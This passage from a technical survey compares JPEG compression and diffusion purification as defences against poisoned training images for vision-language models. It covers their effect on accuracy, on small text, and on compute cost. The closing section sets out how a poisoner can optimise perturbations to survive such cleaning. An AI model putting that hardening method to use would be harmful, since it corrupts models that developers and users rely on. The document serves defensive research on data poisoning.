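Adding more diffusion noise by raising the timestep from 50 to 150 increased accuracy under the SEP poison from 55.1% to 84.0%, but reduced it under EFP, a weak poison, from 81.3% to 74.2%. The undefended model scored 86.6% under EFP, higher than with any defence in the table.

JPEG's results varied much less from poison to poison. It lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data to 85.2%, compared with 90.4% for ECLIPSE, and its accuracy with most poisons was within a few points of that 85.2%. Compression lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data by almost ten points, which suggests a setting coarser than quality 25. In Bhat and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, quality 25 lowered accuracy by about five points. The coarser compression may be why JPEG worked against smooth patterns, which gentle compression tends to preserve.

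On the larger photos of ImageNet, JPEG and ECLIPSE worked about equally well. With ResNet-18, accuracy under the AR poison rose from 25.7% to 59.4% with JPEG and 58.9% with ECLIPSE, while the model trained on clean, compressed photos reached 66.2%. So JPEG can work on ordinary photos, at least when the goal is to restore average accuracy. A targeted poison is a harder test, because any poison that remains only has to change the model's answer for one photo or concept.

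### Teaching an image generator a new object

Styborski and colleagues studied textual inversion, a way to teach an image generator a new object from a few photos. Training adjusts only the vector for a new word. The owner of the photos can poison them so that the word doesn't capture the object. The photos are 512 by 512 pixels, and the poison can change each pixel value by up to about 16 grey levels.

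They mainly measure how similar the generated pictures are to the original, unpoisoned photos, using a separate image encoder. A higher score means the cleaning worked better. The last column covers a poison that moves each photo's features towards those of an unrelated picture, which is close to what Shadowcast does.

| Defence | Clean photos | Poisoned photos, average of six poisons | Feature-matching poison |
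|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Regen (diffusion) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| PDMPure (diffusion) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| JPEG 25 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| JPEG 25, high noise levels only | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| JPEG 25, high noise levels, object mask | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The two diffusion cleaners failed differently. Regen did not harm clean photos, but the poison still worked after cleaning. After PDMPure, poisoned photos were almost as useful as clean ones, but the generator learned little from either because the cleaning had destroyed the object's distinctive features. Only a test on clean photos can distinguish these two failures, and Miao and colleagues don't report one for their VLM.

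JPEG compression alone recovered about two thirds of the similarity lost to poisoning. Diffusion models train at random noise levels. The poisons act mainly at the low and middle levels, so Styborski and colleagues trained only at the higher ones. They also applied a mask so that only errors on the object counted. With JPEG compression and both of these changes, training on the poisoned photos worked as well as training on clean photos without a defence.

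Without JPEG, restricting the noise levels raised the score against the feature-matching poison only from 0.10 to 0.12. After JPEG, the same restriction raised it from 0.33 to 0.44. A weak defence can become useful once compression has damaged the perturbation. But VLM fine-tuning has no noise levels to restrict and computes its loss on words, so only the JPEG step applies directly.

### Why JPEG does better on small classifiers

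In the VLM experiments, JPEG preserved most of DP²-VL's effect and stopped Shadowcast and DPOison-VL in only some tasks. Several factors could plausibly explain the gap with the CIFAR-10 results, but no study has varied these factors one at a time in a VLM.

The number of poisons has the most direct support. When Bhat and colleagues raised the poisoned share from 1% to 10% with the same budget, Narcissus's success rate after JPEG at quality 75 rose from 1.7% to 57.0%. Miao and colleagues poisoned every photo, which may partly explain why their poison survived so well. But Shadowcast needs less than 1%, so the share can't be the whole explanation. The absolute number may matter too. One filter that Hong and colleagues tested caught 431 of 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but the remaining 69 still succeeded on 25% of targets.

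A known, frozen encoder may also contribute. There is some evidence that freezing matters, since in every linear-transfer test more of the attack survived JPEG at quality 75 than when training also adjusted the earlier layers. Training those layers can shift the features that the poison imitates, whereas with a frozen encoder whatever survives JPEG keeps its effect throughout training. The evidence that the attacker's knowledge matters is weaker. Gentle compression failed most clearly on the architecture used to make the poisons, but about the same share of the attack survived on the known ResNet-18 as on DenseNet-121, which the attacker didn't know. The generator in Styborski and colleagues' study also had a known, frozen encoder, yet JPEG at quality 25 undid about two thirds of the feature-matching poison's damage. Nobody has compared JPEG's effect on the same VLM with the encoder frozen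 and unfrozen.

Image size could matter for two reasons. First, a 32 by 32 photo has only 16 JPEG blocks in the brightness channel, while a 336 by 336 photo has 1,764. JPEG preserves brightness differences between blocks well, and in the larger photo these differences can form quite detailed patterns. Second, having more pixel values makes the surviving part of a coordinated perturbation stronger relative to random compression errors, by a factor of about ten here if the same fraction survives.

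The evidence on whether image size affects cleaning is mixed. Both cleaning methods did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But JPEG also did worse on CINIC-10, whose photos are no larger than CIFAR-10's, and it did well on ImageNet and on the generator's 512 by 512 photos. These experiments differ in much more than size, so testing the effect of size would require poisoning the same photos at several resolutions.

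The type of output is the least tested explanation. A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten labels and sees 5,000 training photos of each class, nearly all of them clean in a 1% attack. The classifier keeps learning the correct labels from these clean photos, which counteracts what it learns from any remaining poison. A general set of 3,500 image descriptions, like the one in the Shadowcast experiment, may contain few or no clean photos of the target concept, so there could be little to counteract even a weak remnant of the poison. A developer could test this by adding clean, correctly captioned photos of the concept and measuring whether JPEG then works better.

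Gentler compression may explain part of the gap. The JPEG quality is unknown for Shadowcast and DPOison-VL, and Miao and colleagues didn't test quality below 50. On MobileNetV2, the attack succeeded on 68.8% of targets at quality 75 and on 2.1% at quality 25. Repeating the VLM experiments at quality 25 would require few resources, but such coarse compression could reduce a VLM's performance more than that of a classifier that only has to distinguish a horse from a truck.

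## What cleaning does to small text and fine detail

Purification damages small text far more than the overall scene. When Fu and colleagues ran clean photos through DiffPure, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 44% of its accuracy on questions about text in the photo and 10% on general questions. The damage also matters in training, because a reference answer may include words that the cleaned image no longer shows.

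### Why thin strokes are vulnerable

Small letters in a photo often have strokes only one or two pixels wide, which consist largely of high-frequency patterns. Much of a typical perturbation is also high-frequency, so JPEG can separate the strokes from the perturbation only by strength. Black print on white paper survives ordinary compression because it differs from its background by up to 255 grey levels, about 32 times the usual limit on a perturbation. Faint print is much closer in strength to the perturbation, so compression is more likely to damage it.

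Take a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 levels darker than the paper, in the fourth column of a JPEG block. The DCT turns it into seven horizontal waves with the strengths

$$F(u,0) = -28.3\,\cos\frac{7u\pi}{16}, \qquad u = 1, \dots, 7$$

plus a change in the block's average. At quality 50, the two finest waves round to zero and the other five survive at altered strengths. At quality 10, only the wave with $u = 2$ survives. The decoder then draws a smear four pixels wide, at most 8 levels darker than the block's average, where there used to be a thin line.

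Diffusion purification causes a different kind of error. Suppose that an e differs from a c only by a crossbar of three pixels, or nine colour values, with a contrast of $k$ grey levels. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, even an ideal observer who knows that the letter is one of the two will choose wrongly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{3k}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

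| Noise level (fraction) | Noise in grey levels | Wrong letter, dark print ($k = 200$) | Wrong letter, faint print ($k = 60$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 92 | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.40 | 259 | 12% | 36% |

A diffusion model can also use the rest of the word to infer an unclear letter, if it has learned how words look. Lin and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photos, so it had probably learned little about spelling. When two letters remain possible, repeated sampling draws one of them with crisp edges, and the cleaned picture gives no sign that it may be the wrong one.

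Image codecs that fill in detail with a diffusion model have the same weakness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested one such codec, RDEIC, with the VLM Qwen-Chat-7B. When they reduced the files to roughly a quarter of their size, accuracy on general questions barely changed, from 53.8% to 51.7%. But the codec lost much of the writing in the images, and the score on OCRBench, a 1,000-image reading test, fell from 327 to 166.

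### Accuracy on photos with text

Lin and colleagues measured how much several purifiers reduced accuracy on clean images from TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. The VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, received the photos at their original resolution. They compared settings on 250 questions, each about a different photo, and checked the results on separate photos.

Some figures below are averages over single purified copies (called draws). Others come from a vote among the VLM's answers to several copies.

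| Purifier | Image size | How answers count | Clean cost in points | Clean cost, separate photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps | Resized to 256 × 256 | Vote of 8 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| Divide and Conquer, 200 steps | Original, in tiles | Single draws | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps | Original, in tiles | Single draws | 10.8 | not reported |
| Divide and Conquer, 4 steps | Original, in tiles | Vote of 20 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
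| SSNI | Original, in tiles | Vote of 10 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| DiffCAP | Original, in tiles | Vote of 8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Resizing caused most of the damage. A photo 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to 256 pixels, so a letter 12 pixels tall shrinks to 3, and no denoiser can reliably recover its shape. The figure of 35.7 points comes from a vote over eight copies, and a single resized copy would probably do worse.

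For training data, the single-draw figures are the relevant ones. A vote helps because different draws make different mistakes. If each draw independently gives the right reading 70% of the time, more than half of 20 draws will be right about 95% of the time. But a dataset purified once has only one draw per image, so any letter that draw gets wrong stays wrong throughout training. The relevant loss is therefore 10.8 points, not 4.0, and the difference between them came from unlucky draws.

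The small loss from tiling may be specific to Qwen3-VL-8B. On an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, resizing lowered the score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than tiling did, so tiling lowered it by about 26.5. SSNI and DiffCAP lowered that model's score by only 2.1 and 0.1 points.

Fu and colleagues report larger losses for models that were already worse at reading text. They used 500 photos from TextVQA and 500 from VQAv2, a set of general questions. The "JPEG layer" in the table is a compression step with trainable settings.

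| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text | LLaVA-1.5-7B, general | OpenFlamingo-9B, text | OpenFlamingo-9B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 74.5% | 23.8% | 48.5% |
| JPEG layer | 34.6% | 68.8% | 23.4% | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 67.3% | 13.6% | 45.1% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 70.3% | 18.6% | 46.3% |

DiffPure's poor result on text has been attributed to over-smoothing and distortion of fine features. In a separate measurement on attacked photos, DiffPure's output typically differed from the clean original by 14 to 17 grey levels per pixel, and DiffCAP's by 8 to 10. A purifier can therefore change a photo about twice as much as a poisoner limited to 8 levels can.

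LLaVA-1.5 lost 8.8 points with DiffCAP in this test, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost none in Lin and colleagues' test. The vote of eight and the use of tiles may account for part of the difference, and the two models also differ greatly in how they read text. When Fu and colleagues raised DiffCAP's minimum noise to handle perturbations of 8 levels, the usual poisoning budget, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on 100 text photos fell from 36.9% to 25.1%. That 11.8-point loss is probably a better guide for a defender than the 8.8-point loss.

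### What JPEG costs

In Fu and colleagues' test of JPEG compression, LLaVA-1.5 lost 7% of its accuracy on text questions and a similar 8% on general ones. With 500 photos, the loss on text could partly be chance.

Lin and colleagues tested a range of JPEG qualities on clean web-shop pages, where the VLM had to pick the right one of five products. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point at quality 95, 4.0 at quality 75, 5.0 at quality 50 and 7.5 at quality 10. These figures are little evidence of how compression affects the reading of text, because the choice depended on product photos 176 pixels wide. When the researchers blanked the photo of the right product, accuracy fell to about chance.

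Their experiments on attacked text photos put a loose upper limit on the damage from compression. On perturbed versions of photos that Qwen3-VL-8B could originally read, the model still scored 76.7% after compression at quality 10, an extreme setting. Unless the perturbation somehow helped, compression alone lowered the score by at most about 23 points.

Compression may do more harm to models that read fine detail well. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well VLMs recognise fonts after JPEG compression at qualities 75 and 10. Gemini-3-Flash had the best score on clean images, 66.7%, and lost 10.2 points under JPEG. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under every kind of damage in the test, including blur and noise. The paper attributes Gemini's drop to its reliance on fine details of the letter shapes, which compression destroys. Mild compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to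 61.8%, so compression isn't always harmful. Recognition of text colour stayed above 90% even under severe damage.

JPEG compression can also affect tasks that ask about small markers drawn on an image. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that changes in JPEG quality between 70 and 90, which people can hardly see, can shift accuracy on these tasks enough to reorder models with similar scores.

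### When the answer quotes text that is gone

All these tests cleaned the images given to a finished model, so they measure how much readable text remains, but not what a model learns from cleaned images. After fine-tuning, users normally upload uncleaned photos, and a pretrained model that could already read may still read them well. The losses in these tests could therefore overstate the harm of training on cleaned images. But fine-tuning on them can also teach a model a bad habit that no test of a finished model would reveal.

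Suppose a training example pairs a photo of a receipt with the answer that the total is 17.40. Cleaning has erased the digits, so that $K$ equally likely totals would all produce the same feature vectors. Training still rewards the model for giving the exact total:

$$-\log p\big(\text{17.40} \mid P(F(T(x))),\, q\big)$$

The features can't be used to tell which of the $K$ candidate totals is correct, so across many such examples the model can do no better than give each a probability of $1/K$, for an average loss of $\log K$. Because none of the reference answers is that the total is illegible, training pushes the probability of that reply towards zero, and the model learns to give a plausible number when the total is smudged. It may also memorise the answers to particular photos, which also lowers the loss without requiring it to read the text.

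A crisp but wrong character instead gives the example a wrong label. If the denoiser has redrawn the 7 as a 1, the example pairs a clear 1 with the answer 7. A few such examples may have little effect on a model that sees many correctly drawn digits.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *MiniCPM-V 4.5* that they altered training images to make their VLMs better at recognizing text robustly, but altering the images too strongly made the text impossible to distinguish. Forcing a model to produce the correct text anyway typically leads to hallucination, they write, so they had previously kept the alterations mild.

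VLMs already tend to guess at text they can't read. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, found that models given blurred or partly covered documents filled the gaps with likely text. They blame this partly on instruction tuning, which usually assumes clean documents and so doesn't show a model how to respond to damaged ones. This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, because damaged images can teach a model either to be cautious or to invent text, depending on whether the training answers reflect what is still legible. Purification changes the image but not the answer, so it can teach the model to invent text.

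A VLM can score well on degraded text partly by guessing what it cannot read. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) degraded a set of documents to greyscale JPEGs at 72 dots per inch, with a stamp across each page. A VLM's score fell only from 0.825 to 0.756, partly because it restored standard parts of identifiers from context. On real scans of similar resolution, the same VLM got only 17.6% of answers right. The paper attributes the low score to dirtier and longer documents and to identifiers that the model could not restore from convention.

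Ordinary reading tests may miss a model's tendency to invent text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that high scores on clean modern documents may partly reflect a model's knowledge of language. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) notes that common benchmarks, including OCRBench, were not designed to show whether a model copies text faithfully or silently corrects it. A developer who purifies training data should therefore also test the fine-tuned model on text that nobody could read and count how often it answers anyway. Fine-tuning a second model on the uncleaned version of a trusted dataset would show how much of the guessing came from purification.

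### Training on degraded images

Developers of reading systems deliberately train on damaged images, so degraded training data isn't harmful in itself. *MinerU-Diffusion* (2026) used blur, shadows, distortion and simulated compression damage when training a model to transcribe documents. It adjusted the strength of these effects by task so that the correct transcription still matched the altered image. A defender who purifies a mixed dataset at one fixed setting doesn't make this adjustment.

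Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on compressed images and measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovered. JPEG compression lowered accuracy on SEEDBench, a broad test of image understanding, from 73.8% to 60.6%, and fine-tuning raised it to 64.3%. On POPE, a test of whether the model can tell if an object is present, the score fell from 86.2% to 49.9% and rose to 79.4% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning thus recovered 28% of the loss on SEEDBench and 81% on POPE. They attribute the remaining loss mostly to information that compression destroyed, though a different training method might have recovered more.

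They also trained an adapter to make a compressed image's features match those of its original. For JPEG, it raised the OCRBench score by about 53 points out of 1,000. Training on features avoids the problem of unreadable answers because the model never has to produce the missing text. But these experiments used JPEG qualities between 1 and 6, far lower than a defender would choose, and tested the model on compressed images. The results show that a model can partly adapt to compression if its users' images are compressed too.

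Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three VLMs on about 6,500 instructions, adding random noise to 70% of the images without cleaning them afterward. On clean images from a general benchmark, InternVL2-8B's score fell from 59.9 to 56.2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 33.0 to 30.3, while MiniGPT-4-13B's rose from 26.7 to 26.9. Noise probably wasn't the main cause of the losses, since the training set also included 2,000 safety examples, and fine-tuning on a different safety dataset lowered InternVL2's and LLaVA's scores even more. The benchmark includes some reading, but a loss on small print might not show up in a single overall score.

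Charts and faces have received less direct attention. Wang and colleagues' training set included 467 examples from charts and tables, too few to say much about either. Charts carry an added risk because their thin lines and small axis labels show values that appear nowhere else in the image. The closest evidence on faces is the DP²-VL experiment, which doesn't separate the effect of damage to the faces from the effect of surviving poison.

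### Gentler settings and full resolution

Keeping images at full resolution is the clearest improvement. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the exact layout of the tiles mattered little. With three spacings, the voted score on text photos fell by 3.1 to 7.5 points. Tiling needs more computation than resizing, and it doesn't prevent the denoiser from redrawing letters.

Gentler settings also preserve more detail. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that JPEG compression below a threshold measured for each model did not change any of GPT-4o's or Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on a set of perception tasks. Heavy compression changed an average of 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on the affected tasks. But a setting that leaves a VLM's answers unchanged may also leave the poison working. JPEG at quality 75 left DP²-VL's poison mostly working.

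SSNI may offer a better balance for photos with text, because it did little harm to them and protected them nearly as well as Divide and Conquer at the usual budget. That comparison used votes and an already trained model, so a defender would still have to measure how a single stored denoised copy affects the text and the poison.

### Leaving text uncleaned

A defender could avoid nearly all the loss on text photos by detecting text and keeping the original pixels there. When Lin and colleagues purified only the tiles containing text, the loss on clean photos was 1.13 times that from purifying the whole photo, a difference within the margin of error. Purifying only the other tiles caused no measurable loss.

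Text is also where a perturbation most changes how a VLM interprets photos that contain it. If text were exempt from cleaning, anyone could keep an image, or a region of one, from being cleaned by adding a sign, an overlaid caption or a watermark. The poisoned photo's training caption would still be accurate. Shadowcast needs only a few dozen poisoned images, so an attacker would have to add text to very few.

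It is safer to clean every image and drop the question-answer pairs whose text becomes unreadable. An attacker gains little if a poisoned example is dropped. The loss of reading examples is easier to repair, because a developer can make new ones without collecting pictures from strangers. Yu and colleagues, for example, produced training data by drawing text onto natural scenes and by turning web pages into images. A developer would need to use trusted background photos, since poisoned ones would bring the problem back.

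Dataset builders can also change the training answers to match the cleaned image. He et al. trained a 7B model to copy legible characters, including damaged ones a person could still recognise, and to leave a space for the rest. It beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on their test of reading damaged documents without inventing text, with no significant loss on standard tasks. Applying this to a purified dataset would require a person or program to judge which characters remain legible in every image.

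### Checking the text before and after

A text recogniser can find many of the damaged examples automatically. The developer runs it on each image before and after cleaning and compares the two outputs. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar comparison, based on edit distance, to judge how well an image compressor preserves documents. One common form of the score is

$$1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

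where $a$ and $b$ are the two texts, $d$ is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and the vertical bars give the length.

A high average score doesn't guarantee that every word and number is still correct. If cleaning turns 17.40 into 11.40, that number still scores 0.8, and the error would barely change the average for a full page of text. The developer should check separately that every word and number quoted in the reference answer is still readable in the cleaned image.

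The result also depends on the recogniser. A VLM may fill in a missing word from context, so the check finds no change. A simpler program that reads one character at a time, without a language model, is less likely to hide the damage. But it can't detect damage to very small or unusual writing that it couldn't read in the original, and it can't check the lines of a chart.

The developer could also use the same check to choose among several purified copies of an image, each made with a different random draw, and keep the one whose text best matches the original. This would recover some of the benefit of voting while still storing one image per example. It might also favour copies that are closer to the original in other ways and so retain more of the perturbation. The developer could test for this by running the selection on deliberately poisoned images.

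## The cost of cleaning a whole dataset

Re-encoding a training set as JPEGs takes less than ten hours on one ordinary machine, but diffusion purification can take more compute than the fine-tuning run it protects. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on its 665,000 examples took about 160 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Purifying those examples would take about 11,800 GPU-hours with a slow version of one purifier and about 260 with a fast version.

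### The formula and a worked example

The time to clean a dataset is

$$\text{hours} = \frac{N \times k \times s}{3600 \times G}$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $k$ the number of purified copies (draws) of each, $s$ the seconds per draw and $G$ the number of processors. Adding processors shortens the wait but leaves the total work, $Nks/3600$, unchanged.

Lin and colleagues timed the Divide and Conquer purifier on Nvidia H100 GPUs. One draw on a TextVQA photo took 63.70 seconds with the original 200-step loop and 1.41 seconds with four network evaluations. For 665,000 images and one draw each:

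$$\frac{665{,}000 \times 63.70}{3600} \approx 11{,}800 \qquad\qquad \frac{665{,}000 \times 1.41}{3600} \approx 260$$

On eight GPUs, the slow version would take 61 days and the fast one 33 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $23,500 and $520. The slow version has little advantage over the fast one, since both lost about 11 points on text photos with single draws.

The number of draws matters just as much. Making 20 copies of each image and keeping the best would take about 5,200 GPU-hours, even with the fast version. The certificate by Hong and colleagues, which uses 10,000 noisy copies of the dataset, would take 2.6 million GPU-hours before any training began.

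### Fewer images than examples

The figure of 665,000 overstates the number of images. *DICS* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, lists exactly 665,298 examples in the set, about 40,000 of which are conversations without a picture. *OnceSelect* (2026) counts 624,610 examples with a valid image, which lowers the two totals to about 11,100 and 245 GPU-hours.

Many of these examples also share a picture. *LLaVA-c* (2025) traces 364,100 of them to COCO, a public photo collection whose 2017 training set has 118,287 captioned images, so each COCO photo appears in about three examples on average. Cleaning each file once means processing at most about 379,000 images, which takes 6,700 GPU-hours with the slow version and 148 with the fast one.

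### Compared with the fine-tuning run

Liu and colleagues report that visual instruction tuning took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 160 GPU-hours. *SVIT* (2023) describes a similar run, with the 13B model and a different set of 665,000 examples, that took about 21 hours on eight GPUs. *Less is More* (2024), which follows the LLaVA-1.5 procedure but feeds the language model fewer image vectors, reports about 8 hours for the 7B model and 20 hours for the 13B model. If those runs also used eight GPUs, the 7B model took about 64 GPU-hours.

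Cleaning all 665,000 examples would therefore take about 74 times as much GPU time as the 160-hour tuning run with the 200-step loop, and about 1.6 times as much with four evaluations. Cleaning each file only once with four evaluations would take slightly less GPU time than tuning. These ratios understate the purifier's relative compute needs because its times come from H100s, which are faster than the A100s used for tuning.

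Newer datasets are much larger. The instruction set of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) has 22 million examples. If each had its own image, the fast version would need about 8,600 GPU-hours and the slow one about 390,000.

### JPEG on ordinary processors

JPEG compression needs no GPU. *Shield* (2018), which used it to protect image classifiers, reported that compressing 50,000 ImageNet photos at quality 80 took at most 107 seconds on a quad-core desktop processor, excluding disk access. At that rate, about 467 images per second, 665,000 images would take 24 minutes and 22 million would take 13 hours. A median filter took at least 14 times as long as JPEG, and another classical denoiser at least 22 times as long. Compression ran up to 24 times faster with the video-encoding circuit built into some Intel processors.

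Larger photos take longer to decode. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026), in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, timed 12 decoding programs on cloud machines with 16 virtual processors, using eight parallel workers. The programs processed 39 to 110 images per second, depending on the program and the machine, on a mix of camera originals and social media copies with a median size of 1.23 megapixels. They processed 16 to 40 per second on the originals alone, which had a median size of 12 megapixels.

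Those figures cover only decoding, and a defender must also encode. *Pruned Lightweight Encoders for Computer Vision* (2022) timed both steps on one ARM processor core for images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Encoding took 13 to 17 milliseconds and decoding took 14 to 22. Doing both should therefore take about twice as long as decoding alone, or 3 to 9 hours for 665,000 images like those in the mixed set.

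At that speed, JPEG compression could run during training. LLaVA-1.5's tuning run processed about nine examples per second, and one of these cloud machines could re-encode about 20 to 55 images per second. To keep up with the same run, diffusion denoising would need 13 H100s with the fast version and nearly 590 with the slow one.

### A database of 335,135 images

A test on a retrieval database shows how practical purification is at this scale. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked VLMs that look up image-text pairs in a database before answering. The model uses the three pairs that best match the user's photo and question as evidence, but it isn't trained on the database. For each targeted question, the attacker adds five pairs that support a false answer.

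The attack has two versions. In the clean-label version, the attacker uses an image generator to make a picture that fits the false text, then perturbs it by up to 32 grey levels so that the retrieval model matches it to the user's question. In the dirty-label version, the attacker pairs the user's own unperturbed photo with the false text. On the OVEN database, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering, the clean-label attack produced the false answer for 88% of 50 questions and the dirty-label attack for 96%.

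The defence was a zero-shot purifier, which needs no training on the attack. It applies a linear transformation to remove the perturbation and then uses a diffusion model to restore the content. The purifier processed all 335,135 images in the database as well as the attacker's images. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs retrieved | False answers given |
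|---|---|---|
| Clean-label (perturbed image) | 65 points | 66 points |
| Dirty-label (mismatched text) | 26.7 points | 4 points |

The dirty-label images had no perturbation to remove. Their retrieval rate may have fallen because the purified copy no longer matched the user's photo exactly, but the system still retrieved enough pairs to mislead the model almost as often as before.

Without any attack, purification reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%. That is six fewer correct answers out of 50, so the true drop could be noticeably smaller or larger. Purification also reduced the false answers caused by the clean-label attack, by far too much to be chance. But this result is for retrieval, where purification only has to lower a poisoned image's rank, so it doesn't show how much poison would survive fine-tuning.

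The whole job took about 23 hours on four A100s, or 92 GPU-hours. That is about one GPU-second per image, close to the 1.41 seconds of the fast Divide and Conquer purifier. The Poisoned-MRAG paper calls this overhead significant and the method less practical for large-scale deployment. It seems manageable for a one-off cleaning, since at the same rate LLaVA-1.5's 624,610 image examples would need about 170 GPU-hours, roughly as many as one tuning run.

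The attacker took less than a minute to perturb one image on a single A6000 GPU, so the five images for one question took under five minutes. The defender spent more than 1,000 times as long, because a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned has to purify all of them.

### Resolution, tiles and steps

Lin and colleagues also timed several purifiers on web-shop pages of 960 by 540 pixels:

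| Purifier | Seconds per draw | GPU-hours per 100,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, 200 steps | 45.57 | 1,266 |
| SSNI | 12.35 | 343 |
| Divide and Conquer, four steps | 1.05 | 29 |
| DiffCAP | 0.57 | 16 |
| Divide and Conquer, four steps, page resized to 256 × 256 | 0.29 | 8 |

Cutting the number of network evaluations from 200 to 4 makes purification about 43 times faster on these pages. SSNI and DiffCAP both denoise in two steps, so SSNI probably spends most of its 12 seconds estimating how much noise to add. The number of denoising steps can therefore be a poor guide to a method's running time.

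The number of tiles also has a large effect on cleaning time. With Lin and colleagues' overlapping tiles, a shop page needs 15, a photo of 1,024 by 768 pixels needs 20, and a typical COCO photo of 640 by 480 pixels needs 6. Once there are many tiles, time grows roughly in proportion to their number. The full page took 0.07 seconds per tile, but a page shrunk to a single tile took 0.29 seconds.

The difference suggests that processing one tile at a time leaves much of the GPU idle. A defender with small images can batch tiles from several images together. At 0.07 seconds per tile, a COCO-sized photo would take about 0.42 seconds instead of 1.41, and 379,000 of them would take about 44 GPU-hours. The estimate of 260 GPU-hours for LLaVA-1.5 is therefore probably several times too high for a defender who removes duplicates and fills each batch.

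Shrinking images before cleaning them saves even more GPU time. At LLaVA-1.5's input size, each image needs only four tiles, so the same 379,000 files would take about 29 GPU-hours. But the noise then damages small text more, and the cleaned set would be of little use for a later model that accepts larger images.

### One-pass purifiers

Branch and colleagues say their autoencoder is more than 50 times faster than purifiers that refine an image in hundreds of steps. They base this on the number of network passes and give no table of measured times. The time per pass can vary greatly between networks, and their largest model has 300 million parameters.

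Even if the speed-up held for photos larger than the 32 by 32 pixels tested, it would cut the 11,800 GPU-hours to about 235, only slightly fewer than the 260 that a diffusion purifier needs with four evaluations. A one-pass network saves more when the alternative takes hundreds of steps. The defender may also have to train the one-pass network on larger images first, which the formula leaves out, whereas off-the-shelf diffusion models already exist.

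Branch and colleagues purify each small batch of images as it enters training. This repeats the work in every pass over the data and in every later run.

### Cleaning once and cleaning less

A defender who stores the cleaned images only has to clean them once. Spread over ten fine-tuning runs, the 260 GPU-hours of cleaning average 26 per run, about a sixth of the 160 for tuning. A slower purifier is therefore more practical for developers who try several models or settings on the same data than for those who train once. When new images arrive, only those need cleaning.

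Choosing a smaller training set before cleaning also reduces the compute needed. Liu and colleagues found that randomly dropping up to 75% of LLaVA's training mixture did not significantly lower performance. Cleaning the remaining quarter would take about 65 GPU-hours. *OnceSelect* picks 93,692 of the 624,610 image examples, which would take about 37 GPU-hours to clean. Because it selects examples based on their images and instructions, an attacker might be able to craft poisons that it is likely to select. Random selection avoids that risk and removes poisons at the same rate as clean examples.

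Cleaning only images from untrusted sources may save the most compute. COCO dates from 2014, seven years before CLIP, so nobody could have optimised its original photos against that encoder. If a defender's files match the original release, purifying them would only remove detail. If a developer adds 10,000 new web images to such a trusted collection, cleaning just those takes about 4 GPU-hours with four evaluations and 177 with the 200-step loop.

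If a developer cleans images from only one source and the cleaning leaves a faint blur, the model could learn to link the blur with that source's style of answer. The developer can check for this by also cleaning a small random sample of the trusted images and comparing the model's answers to the cleaned and original versions.

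## Poisons that survive the cleaning

A poisoner who expects the defender to clean the training images can optimise each perturbation to work after cleaning. This hardening raised Shadowcast's success after JPEG compression in most settings. The evidence on hardening against diffusion comes from attacks on already trained models, where hardening lowered accuracy with one purifier from 87.5% to 57.5%. Other poisons need no hardening because they mislead the model through visible image content or through the text.

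### Optimising for the cleaned image

An ordinary Shadowcast poison $x_p$ has features close to those of $x_A$, a photo of concept A. But a model that trains on cleaned images receives $F(T(x_p))$, and the cleaning step $T$ may have moved these features back towards those of an ordinary photo of B. A hardened poison minimises the distance after cleaning:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \mathbb{E}_T \, \lVert F(T(x_p)) - F(x_A) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p - x_B \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

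Here $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over the versions of the cleaning step that the poisoner prepares for, such as JPEG compression at several quality settings or diffusion denoising with many random draws.

To improve the image gradually, the poisoner needs to know how a small change to each pixel affects the cleaned result. JPEG's rounding hides these effects, so the poisoner replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation during optimisation. The network in a diffusion purifier is already smooth, but the purifier's random noise makes the effects vary between runs, so the poisoner averages over several.

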